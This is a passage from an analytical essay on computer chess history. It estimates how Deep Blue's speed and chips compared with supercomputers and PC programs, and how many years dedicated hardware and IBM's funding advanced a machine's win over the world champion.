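| Rating, US scale | 3400 | About 2945 to 2975, over six games |

Deep Blue was about eight times slower than planned, which accounts for a little over one of the two or three missing plies and about 230 of the 425 to 455 missing rating points. Each extra ply also seems to have added less strength than the builders had assumed, which would explain the remaining 200 or so points. The 1990 rating forecast was based on speed alone, but Deep Blue also had a far better evaluation function than Deep Thought, so the extra speed may have added even less strength. A performance rating from six games against one opponent is weak evidence for this, however.

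The later estimate, 150 million positions per second for an even match, came much closer to Deep Blue's actual score of 3.5 points. By that estimate, Deep Blue should have been about 20 rating points weaker than Kasparov at 126 million positions per second, and scored 2.8. At 200 million, it should have been about 30 rating points stronger and scored 3.3.

The agreement may be partly luck. Hsu and colleagues had given Kasparov an extra 200 rating points for having studied the machine's games. In 1997 he had the six games of the first match to study, but the team had since redesigned the evaluation function, so much of what he had learned no longer applied. Without the 200 points, the same method predicts a score of 4.4 to 4.8 for Deep Blue. The calculation also assumed that all the improvement would come from speed and none from the better evaluation function.

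## How far the chess machines ran ahead of general-purpose computers

In May 1997 Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second, while the fastest commercial chess program on a PC examined a few hundred thousand. Chess machines had not always been so far ahead. For much of the 1980s their main rivals were programs on supercomputers, which twice caught up with them in speed.

### Positions per second from 1978 to 1997

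Many of the speeds for ordinary computers come from Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz. He listed them from memory in the forum thread *Nodes per second*, after a member named Don asked for historical figures. The figure for 1990 is more reliable because *Chess and supercomputers* (Hyatt and Nelson, 1990) reported it at the time. The last column of the table divides the chess machine's speed by the ordinary computer's.

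| Year | Chess machine | Positions per second | Program on an ordinary computer | Positions per second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Second Belle | 5,000 | Chess 4.7, Cyber 176 | 3,600 | 1.4 times |
| 1983 | Third Belle ($17,000) | 160,000 | Cray Blitz (on a $10 million computer in 1982) | 10,000–20,000 | 8–16 times |
| 1986 | Hitech | 120,000–175,000 | Cray Blitz | 100,000–160,000 | About even |
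| 1987 | ChipTest ($500–$1,000 in parts) | 400,000–500,000 | Cray Blitz, at its 1986 speed | 100,000–160,000 | 2.5–5 times |
| 1990 | Deep Thought (about $5,000 in seed money) | 750,000 | Cray Blitz | 200,000 | About 4 times |
| 1994 | Deep Thought 2 | 3–7 million | Cray Blitz, 32-processor Cray T90 | 7 million at its peak | Even or behind |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 126 million | Fastest commercial program on a PC | 140,000–350,000 | 360–900 times |

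Belle's 1980 speed lead had disappeared by 1986, because Hitech was no faster than Belle while Cray Blitz had moved to faster computers. Hitech and Cray Blitz were also evenly matched at the 1986 world computer chess championship. They finished in a four-way tie, and Cray Blitz took the title on tie-break after beating Hitech in the last round. ChipTest and Deep Thought restored the special-purpose machines' lead, but by about 1994 Cray Blitz could run as fast as Deep Thought 2. Deep Blue then examined 18 times as many positions per second as Cray Blitz ever had.

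The difference in cost never closed. At the speeds Hyatt gave for 1983, Belle examined roughly 5,000 to 9,000 times as many positions per second per dollar as Cray Blitz. This comparison favors Belle, because its price covers only parts and a Cray's owner could use the machine for much besides chess. Still, the difference in cost explains why a few graduate students could compete with a supercomputer.

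Positions per second are also an imperfect measure. Replying to Sceviour in *How fast was the Cray?*, Hyatt recalled that Cray Blitz and Belle both searched about eight plies in 1983, although Belle examined eight times as many positions. Eight times the speed should have been worth more than one extra ply. Hyatt blamed limitations in Belle's circuits. For example, Belle could not begin with the best move stored in its table from an earlier search, so alpha-beta pruning saved it less work. Hyatt was Belle's competitor, writing decades later, but his explanation is technically sound.

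Much slower programs could also beat the fast machines. Marsland notes that the microcomputer program Rebel would have won the 1986 world championship if it had used its advantage in the last round. Late in 1989, Mephisto, another microcomputer program, beat Deep Thought at the North American championship. A contributor to Don's thread recalled that a commercial Fidelity chess computer from about 1988 examined some 2,000 positions per second. If Mephisto ran at a similar speed, it beat a machine several hundred times faster.

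### A higher start or faster growth

Belle reached master level in about 1982, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 15 years, or 180 months, later. The average time in which speed doubled was

$$\frac{180}{\log_2(126{,}000{,}000/160{,}000)}\approx\frac{180}{9.6}\approx 19\text{ months}$$

With IBM's figure of 200 million positions per second for Deep Blue, the doubling time is a little under 18 months. Counting from 1980, when Belle had already reached its full speed, gives 21 months. All these figures are close to the usual pace for computer chips, whose transistor counts doubled about every 18 to 24 months.

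| Computers | Start | End | Increase in speed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess machines | Belle, 1980 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 790 times | 21 months |
| Chess machines, first part | Belle, 1980 | Deep Thought, 1988 | 4.7 times | 43 months |
| Chess machines, second part | Deep Thought, 1988 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 170 times | 14 months |
| Supercomputers | Chess 4.7, 1978 | Cray Blitz, 1994 | 1,900 times | 18 months |
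| Microcomputers | Fidelity, 1988 | Fastest PC program, 1997 | 70–175 times | 15–18 months |

The chess machines started out faster than ordinary computers but did not improve faster over the whole period. Belle's third version was 32 times as fast as its second, a gain that took supercomputers about seven and a half years at their average pace. After that, the chess machines hardly got faster until 1987, and then they improved quickly for ten years.

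Even in those ten years, the chess machines did not widen their lead over microcomputers by much. Deep Thought was about 375 times as fast as the Fidelity machine in 1988, and Deep Blue was 360 to 900 times as fast as a PC program in 1997. The comparison is rough because the Fidelity speed comes from one person's memory, but that figure would have to be far off for the chess machines to have improved much faster than microcomputers.

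Most of the growth after 1988 came from using more processors. One of Deep Thought's processors could examine about 500,000 positions per second, and one of Deep Blue's chips about 2.4 million. Speed per processor therefore rose less than fivefold in almost nine years, doubling about every four years. Over the same period the number of processors rose from two to 480. Using that many became practical once a complete processor fitted on one chip.

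The individual chips improved slowly because designing one took years and the team had other priorities. Hsu wrote in his 1998 conference slides that the 1997 chip's 0.6-micron process was not state of the art and that its design was not optimised for speed. He estimated that a new design in a 0.35-micron process could examine 30 million positions per second, at least 12 times as many as the 1997 chip. He judged a faster design too risky for Deep Blue in the time available.

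A programmer with a general-purpose computer could move to a new model every year or two. Hyatt (1993) reported in *Cray Blitz Evaluation* that Cray Blitz ran at about 500,000 positions per second on a Cray C90, up from 200,000 in 1990. Getting the most out of such a computer still took a lot of programming. Posting as bob in the thread *Cray Blitz*, Hyatt said that about 20,000 lines of Cray assembly language had made the program ten times faster. Without them, its peak of 7 million positions per second would have been about 700,000, roughly Deep Thought's speed in 1988.

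### What a chip was worth in ordinary instructions

Deep Blue's builders also compared the chip directly with a general-purpose computer by estimating how many instructions such a computer would need to do the chip's work on one position. Their estimates grew more than tenfold in four years.

| Year of estimate | Instructions per position | Positions per second, one chip | Equivalent instructions per second |
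|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2,000–3,000 | 3–5 million | 10 billion |
| 1998 | 10,000–40,000 | 2.5 million | 25–100 billion |
| 1999 | Up to 40,000 | 2–2.5 million | 100 billion |

The range for 1998 comes from dividing the instructions per second on Hsu's slides by the chip's speed. Fotland, who heard Hsu present the slides, noted an estimate of about 10,000 instructions, the bottom of the range, in *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998). Hsu's article the following year gives 40,000 as the maximum in one passage and as the average in another.

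The estimates probably differ mainly because they measured different things. Hsu and colleagues described their 1995 figure as an assumption about "coding efficiency", which suggests they had in mind a well-written program that reaches the same result as the chip. The later figure seems to count the instructions needed to imitate everything the circuits do. The chip also changed between the first estimate and the last, but far too little to account for the difference. The 1997 version had about 50% more transistors than the first and recognised about 25% more chess features.

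Hsu deliberately chose methods for the chip that would be wasteful in software, such as working out every move in a position to produce one. This extra work takes almost no extra time in a circuit, which does it in parallel, but an ordinary processor needs an instruction for every step.

A program can also skip the slow part of the evaluation in most positions, as the chip did. Even if that part accounted for nearly all of the 40,000 instructions, a program that computed it for only 15 percent of positions would average about 6,000 instructions per position. It could save more work by storing results. Pawns move rarely, so the same arrangement of pawns recurs in many positions. According to Hyatt, Cray Blitz found 99 percent of its pawn scores and more than 95 percent of its king-safety scores already stored during a typical ten-ply search.

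The speeds of real programs support the lower estimate. Chess 4.8 examined nearly 4,000 positions per second on a computer running 18 million instructions per second, or about 4,500 instructions per position. In 1997 the research program DarkThought examined 200,000 positions per second on a 500-megahertz processor, or 2,500 clock cycles per position. Fritz used about 900 cycles per position on a 150-megahertz Pentium in 1996. These programs had simpler evaluation functions than Deep Blue, so a faithful software version of Deep Blue would have been slower than they were, but probably not by a factor of ten or more.

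Deep Blue's apparent lead depends heavily on how many instructions a general-purpose computer is estimated to need per position. A 200-megahertz PC that executed one instruction per clock cycle could run Deep Blue's evaluation and search at 80,000 positions per second if each position took 2,500 instructions, but at only 5,000, Belle's speed in 1978, if each took 40,000.

| | 2,500 instructions per position | 40,000 instructions per position |
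|---|---|---|
| PCs needed to equal one chip | 30 | 480 |
| PCs needed to equal Deep Blue at 126 million positions per second | About 1,600 | About 25,000 |
| Years for one PC to catch up, doubling every 18 months | 16 | 22 |

The lower estimate better indicates how long ordinary computers would need, because nobody writing a chess program would copy the circuits step by step. The higher estimate is a fair measure of how much parallel work the chip did.

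### Ten games at a PC's speed

Early in 1997 the team tested one of the new chips against two leading commercial programs, and it won all ten games. The chip ran at 70 percent of its normal clock speed, and a hardware bug cut its efficiency to between a tenth and a fifth of normal, so it searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, 7 to 14 percent of its usual speed. Hsu writes that this was about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a 180-megahertz Pentium Pro PC.

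Hsu concluded, with about 95 percent confidence, that the slowed chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than the commercial programs in games between machines. A player 200 points stronger has an expected score of .76 per game, so if there are no draws, the chance of winning ten in a row is $0.76^{10}$, or about 6 percent. With a smaller advantage, a 10–0 result would be even less likely.

This reversed the situation in 1990, when Hsu estimated that the best commercial programs would be about 300 points stronger than the university machines at equal speed. He had expected the chip to be only slightly ahead. In a note that Hyatt quoted in a newsgroup discussion, Hsu credited the result to patching the holes in Deep Blue's play "that Gary could drive a truck thru". Kasparov had said at a press conference before the rematch, according to the same discussion, that Deep Blue should beat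 the PC programs 8–2, but the team already knew that a single slowed chip had done better.

That discussion began with a different account of the games. In *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington*, brucemo (1997) reported from his notes that the chip searched 2 million positions per second with some search extensions turned off, and that its opponents ran on 90-megahertz Pentiums. He gave the time limits as 10 to 30 minutes per player for the whole game. If Fritz's speed is typical, a program on such a PC would have examined about 100,000 positions per second. The chip would then have been 20 times as fast, which by Belle's measurements is worth about 330 rating points. With that advantage and no draws, it would win all ten games about one time in four, even if its evaluation function were no better than its opponents'.

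Hsu's version is more reliable. He gave it in 1997 and repeated it in his 1999 article, where he blamed the low speed on the bug. brucemo warned that he might have confused the speed with another version's. But Hsu gives no time limits for these games, so they may well have been played as quickly as the notes say. Ten quick games would still be good evidence of the chip's strength relative to the PC programs, though not of how it would do in tournament play.

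The team played another 30 games with either one chip or Deep Blue Jr., which had several. The chess machines won these by 28 points to 2, which brought their total score to 95 percent over 40 games. Hsu estimated that this score meant a lead of 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula. The larger sample is weaker evidence about evaluation than the first ten games, because the chess chips were also much faster in many of the added games.

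Hsu warned that the result had no bearing on the machines' real playing strength. The commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, and the chips repeatedly exploited the same ones. A human opponent might not have those weaknesses, so a 300-point advantage over PC programs would not necessarily carry over to games against grandmasters.

Because the slowed chip and the PC programs examined about as many positions per second, the 10–0 score must have come mainly from differences in evaluation and search. Hsu named evaluation as the key, and he was probably right, because the chip's search was fairly simple. The special hardware still mattered because it could apply thousands of chess features to each position with almost no loss of speed. A PC using the same evaluation function would have been about 30 to 70 times slower than the slowed chip by Hsu's higher estimate, and two to four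 times slower by the lower one.

### The lead over a PC in 1997

Hsu matched the slowed chip's speed to that of the fastest commercial program, so it can also be used to calculate the full machine's lead. Other figures in Don's thread are in or near the same range, 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. Fritz examined 170,000 a second on a Pentium in February 1996, and Hyatt's own PC program, Crafty, examined 70,000 on one Pentium Pro and about 300,000 on four.

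At its average of 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue was 360 to 900 times as fast as the PC program. At IBM's figure of 200 million, it was about 570 to 1,430 times as fast. The whole range, from about 400 to 1,400 times, corresponds to between 8.6 and 10.5 doublings:

$$1.5\times\log_2 400\approx 13\text{ years},\qquad 1.5\times\log_2 1{,}400\approx 16\text{ years}$$

if the speed of PC programs doubled every 18 months.

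Some of this lead was wasted work, since the team roughly estimated that the full machine completed a search only 38 to 58 times as fast as one chip. One chip at normal speed was 7 to 14 times as fast as the PC program. Multiplying these ratios gives a lead of about 270 to 830 times, or 12 to 15 years. The PC programs could narrow the lead further with null-move pruning, which Deep Blue did not use.

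A later measurement suggests that 18 months was a reasonable doubling time, if the PC could have more than one processor. In a message that Vinvin posted in *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002 ?*, ChessBase gives the speed of its program Deep Fritz in September 2002 as 3.5 million positions per second. Doubling every 18 months from the 1997 range would give 1.6 to 4.1 million. But Deep Fritz ran on a server with eight 900-megahertz processors, far more powerful than most PCs of the time. Deep Blue had been 36 times as fast five years earlier.

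## Whether dedicated engineering and money brought the date forward

Later matches in which programs without custom chips played Kasparov and his successor suggest that Deep Blue won three to nine years before an ordinary computer would have, most likely about five. These matches are only the closest substitute for observing what would have happened without Deep Blue, which nobody can do.

### Champions against ordinary computers

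In 1998 PC programs were already dangerous opponents in fast games but not yet at tournament speed. Hsu reports that Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world rankings, lost to one of them 4.5 to 1.5 in blitz and other shortened games but beat it 1.5 to 0.5 at tournament speed.

In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as world champion, played Deep Fritz in Bahrain. The program examined about 3.5 million positions per second on an eight-processor server. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, records that Kramnik won the second and third games, lost the fifth and sixth, and drew the match 4–4. Kasparov, still the highest-rated player, drew matches against two other commercial programs in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game, so the score makes the program look a little better than it was.

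Regan estimated how well both sides played by comparing their moves with the analysis of Rybka 3, a strong later program, and converting the result into a rating. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Year | Machine or program | Opponent | Score | Rating of its moves | Rating of the opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
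| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4–4 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3–3 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Kasparov | 2–2 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5–0.5 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4–2 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

By this measure, ordinary computers had caught up with Deep Blue by 2000. Deep Junior's moves at a tournament in Dortmund that year were rated 2845, and it scored 4.5 points out of nine. The method gives higher ratings to moves that resemble Rybka's, and the margins of error are wide, so Deep Junior could have been well above or below Deep Blue's level. The ratings also suggest that Kramnik played better in 2002 than Kasparov had in 1997. If so, Deep Fritz's draw with Kramnik may have been as good a result as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

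Custom hardware was still competitive then. Hydra, a machine that used programmable chips, beat the commercial program Shredder 5.5–2.5 in Abu Dhabi in 2004. Its score against Adams, an English grandmaster who had been in the world's top ten, corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points, though six games give only a rough estimate. Newborn thought the Adams match was perhaps the first major one in which a computer crushed a top grandmaster. But Hydra never played a match against Kasparov or Kramnik.

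### Hsu's plan for a desktop champion

Hsu expected to beat the champion with a desktop computer much sooner. In 1999 he wrote that he was forming a start-up to make a consumer chess chip, which could let a desktop machine win a formal match against the champion "as early as the year 2000". He based this on advances in chip production. He thought one chip could be faster than the whole of Deep Blue if it held four chess processors and was made with a 0.18-micron process, compared with 0.6 microns in 1997.

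Gasch (1999), in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft*, reported on a talk Hsu gave that October, a week after leaving IBM. Hsu had not started on the new machine, which was to be a single chess card for a normal PC, but the schedule had already slipped. He now expected the match in 2001 or 2002 and gave himself a better than even chance of winning.

Hsu also needed an opponent. *The Week in Chess 271* (Crowther, 2000) published his dispute with Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams. Hsu wrote that he had spent more than a year and some of his own money obtaining the rights to IBM's chip. He said he could build the machine without further funding and was ready to work on it for another year and a half. Williams answered that Kasparov wanted substantial prize money and a machine that had first proved itself against other programs. Hsu's potential sponsors seemed interested only in a world title match, which Williams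 had ruled out.

Hsu gave up in January 2000 and never built the machine. Quah (2000), in the newspaper column *Awaiting foreign flavours*, reported Hsu's explanation that the old chip was not commercially viable and that without a match he could hardly find the energy to design a new one.

So nobody tested the forecast. Its technical part was plausible, since Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik in 2002 at a small fraction of the speed Hsu had in mind. But IBM had paid for the match as well as the machine, and a computer strong enough to beat the champion in 2000 would still have needed someone to persuade him to play it.

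### The case for several years

Deep Blue won in 1997, five years before Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik and nine years before Deep Fritz beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, also dates machines passing humans to 2006. It compares the best human rating with the best rating on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, while the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts adds that winning one match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player in 1997.

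The date of the crossing could easily be wrong by a few years. The association rates programs from their games against one another, so its ratings may not match those of human players. In 2006 it was still testing programs on a 1,200-megahertz processor that had been on sale for about six years. On the best computers available, programs would have passed Kasparov's rating sooner.

Deep Blue's speed lead over PCs gives a much longer estimate of the time gained, but that estimate is far too high because better software soon made up for most of the difference in speed. In 1997 the lead equaled 12 to 16 years of PC progress, which implies that a PC would have caught up between 2009 and 2013. Ordinary computers were already drawing with champions in 2002, when Deep Fritz was 36 times slower than Deep Blue.

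A reasonable middle estimate is that dedicated engineering and money brought the date forward by five years, because an ordinary computer was about even with the champion by 2002. The figure could be as low as three years. Deep Junior may already have been good enough in 2000, but no champion played a comparable match that year.

### Why the Swedish list shows no jump

If one project brought the date forward by several years, the history of computer chess might show a jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018. It used the highest rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year, taken from Wikipedia without checking, and assumed that ratings rise in a straight line.

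Deep Blue is not on that list, so the data could not have shown a jump that it caused. The association plays thousands of games between programs on standard hardware, and Deep Blue ran only with its own chips. The list shows that commercial programs improved quite steadily on ordinary computers. The largest jump, worth four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association moved some programs to a faster computer just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared.

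It is possible to add Deep Blue by hand. The best program on the list had a rating of 1631 in 1984 and 2902 in 2006, which gives an average gain of

$$\frac{2902-1631}{22}\approx 58\text{ points per year}$$

A straight line between those ratings puts the best ordinary program at about 2350 in May 1997. Deep Blue's performance rating of 2875 was about 525 points higher, or about nine years ahead. That is just below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, and the typical error of 100 points in Deep Blue's rating could shift the estimate by nearly two years in either direction. So AI Impacts might have found no ten-year jump even with Deep Blue included, although Deep Blue's jump would have been by far the largest in the series. The calculation is not independent evidence for a gain of nine years, because the line depends on the same 2006 rating.

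### The case for a small effect

Berliner's trend line had pointed to a computer champion by 1998. If progress would have followed that line without IBM's project, the project brought the date forward by only a year. But Berliner drew the line through machines that had also been funded, including Belle, Hitech and the Northwestern program on its supercomputer. The Swedish list roughly shows progress without such machines. Its line was steeper, at 58 points per year against Berliner's 44, but it started so much lower that it reached Kasparov's rating eight years later.

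A stronger argument is that another sponsor could have taken IBM's place with a general-purpose supercomputer. Cray Blitz reached 7 million positions per second on a Cray in 1994, twice the speed at which Deep Fritz drew with Kramnik eight years later. The two programs did different amounts of work on each position, and making a program run well on a Cray took years. Even so, the comparison suggests that by the mid-1990s the fastest general-purpose computers needed only a good enough program to challenge the champion.

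### Modern programs on old computers

Several people have tried to measure how well old computers could have played chess with better software. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a forum member called hippke estimated how well Stockfish 8, a free program released in 2016, would have played on the PCs of earlier decades.

hippke started from Stockfish 8's published rating of 3302, which it had earned while examining about 17.5 million positions per move. The program then played a copy with half as much time, that copy played one with a quarter, and so on, and hippke subtracted the rating difference at each step. The last column below converts the number of positions into the speed needed at three minutes per move.

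| Positions per move | Estimated rating | Positions per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 97,000 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 6,100 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 760 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 380 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 95 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 24 |

The program lost only 14 points at the first halving but 335 at the last. A strong program therefore loses little on a slower computer unless the computer is very slow.

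hippke had first estimated, in 2020, that Stockfish 8 would equal Kasparov on a 100-megahertz 486 PC, a model available in 1994. The 2021 article used measured speeds for Stockfish on old processors and moved the date to 1997, about nine years before ordinary PC programs reached that level. Its own figures allow an earlier date. Reaching Kasparov's 2851 takes about 83,000 positions per move, or some 460 per second at the pace of a championship match. According to the article, a 386 PC from 1989 manages about 1,000. hippke warns that the speeds matched to early years could be wrong by a factor of a few, but 1997 still looks cautious.

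A newer test compares the program with one that had played a champion. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025), by EvilNalu, assumes a rating of about 2800 for the version of Fritz from the Bahrain match, running at its 2002 speed. Stockfish 1.0 did slightly better than Fritz in 100 fast games, so EvilNalu rated it 2850. Stockfish 1.0 then played Stockfish 17.1, which ran on a tiny computer with far less thinking time.

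At the equivalent of 50 positions per second, Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points out of 100, a performance rating of about 2750. At 100 positions per second it scored 59.5, or about 2900. Deep Blue had examined over a million times as many positions per second. The slow Stockfish usually got good positions but sometimes blundered when short of time. Stockfish's developers wrote in their 2026 announcement of version 18 that it is stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware.

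None of these ratings comes from games against people, and informal estimates vary widely. In the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, one user put Stockfish 11 at 2900 to 2950 on a 75-megahertz Pentium. In *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, hammerklavier was confident only of 2500 to 2600 for Stockfish 7 at 180,000 positions per move. The table by hippke implies about 3000 for Stockfish 8 at the same number of positions.

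### Why nobody had that software in 1997

Much of the improvement came from searching fewer moves. Regan describes late move reductions, a method in which a program searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. Together with null-move pruning, it can cut the growth of the search from about six times per ply to less than two. If the search doubles with each ply, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about ten plies instead of four, though each ply adds less strength.

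Ordinary processors also became better suited to chess. A 64-bit processor can store one bit for each of the board's 64 squares in a single number. A program can then update a rook's moves along a rank in two machine cycles, which reduced the advantage of custom circuits.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the 1990s than their ratings suggest, because programmers developed Stockfish on modern computers, which nobody had in 1994. They typically test a change in thousands of fast games and use large numbers of positions to set the weights of the evaluation function. Stockfish 17.1 also has a neural network, which needs training on a modern computer and would not fit into the memory of a very old PC.

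In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested two matches to separate these effects. In one, a new program runs on an old computer, to find out how little computing power it needs to beat the old program. In the other, the old program runs on a new computer, to find out how much it needs to beat the new one. The first measures how much software improved at the old task, while the second also includes how much software adapted to faster machines. He wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules if producing them had taken more computing power than the old program's developers could have obtained.

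A one-sided version of the second match suggests a very large software gain. In the forum debate *The future of computer chess*, Zhukov (2025) posted a result in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network, despite having a thousand times as much thinking time. Another programmer, Christopher Whittington, objected that Stockfish depends on large memories and high speed, and guessed that most of the progress had come from hardware that made the new methods possible. Zhukov had pointed to ice4, a program of only 4,096 bytes with a rating of 3151. This is evidence that a strong program need not be large, but ice4 earned its rating on modern computers.

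An ordinary PC of the mid-1990s was probably fast enough to play at the champion's level, but only with software that programmers later developed using much faster machines. Custom chips were a way to reach that level without waiting for the software.

### Cheap chips, full-time work and a large machine

Cheap chip production gave the project its lead by making Hsu's student chip possible, and Deep Thought then needed only about $5,000 in seed money. By 1990 Deep Thought's official rating was equivalent to about 2450 to 2480 on the international scale. Based on the straight-line trend in the Swedish list, it was already about nine years ahead of ordinary programs, the same lead Deep Blue had in 1997. IBM's money therefore maintained the lead over microcomputers but did not make it much larger.

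The team could not have kept that lead with the student chip. At the rate Deep Thought 2 was improving, machines with that chip would have reached Kasparov's level in about 2003, after Deep Fritz had drawn with Kramnik. Full-time work on a new chip and its software brought that date forward by about six years. The work also made the machine play better at any given speed. Even when slowed down, the new chip won all ten games against PC programs.

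The size of the final machine mattered less, but it probably decided the 1997 match. Deep Blue Jr. had 24 chips, a twentieth as many as Deep Blue. If they worked together at 50 to 80 percent efficiency, Deep Blue Jr. searched as fast as 12 to 19 perfectly coordinated chips. The team estimated that the full machine searched as fast as 38 to 58. Deep Blue was therefore two to five times as fast as Deep Blue Jr., which adds roughly 75 to 175 rating points at Belle's rate. Hsu's ratings, above 2700 for Deep Blue Jr. and about 2875 for Deep Blue, differ by a similar amount.

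At a rating of 2700, Deep Blue Jr. would have been expected to score about two points out of six against Kasparov, the same as Deep Blue's score in 1996. If chip speed doubled every 18 months, the small machine would have needed one and a half to three and a half years to make up the difference. A faster chip could have made it up at once, but the team had ruled one out as too risky before the rematch.
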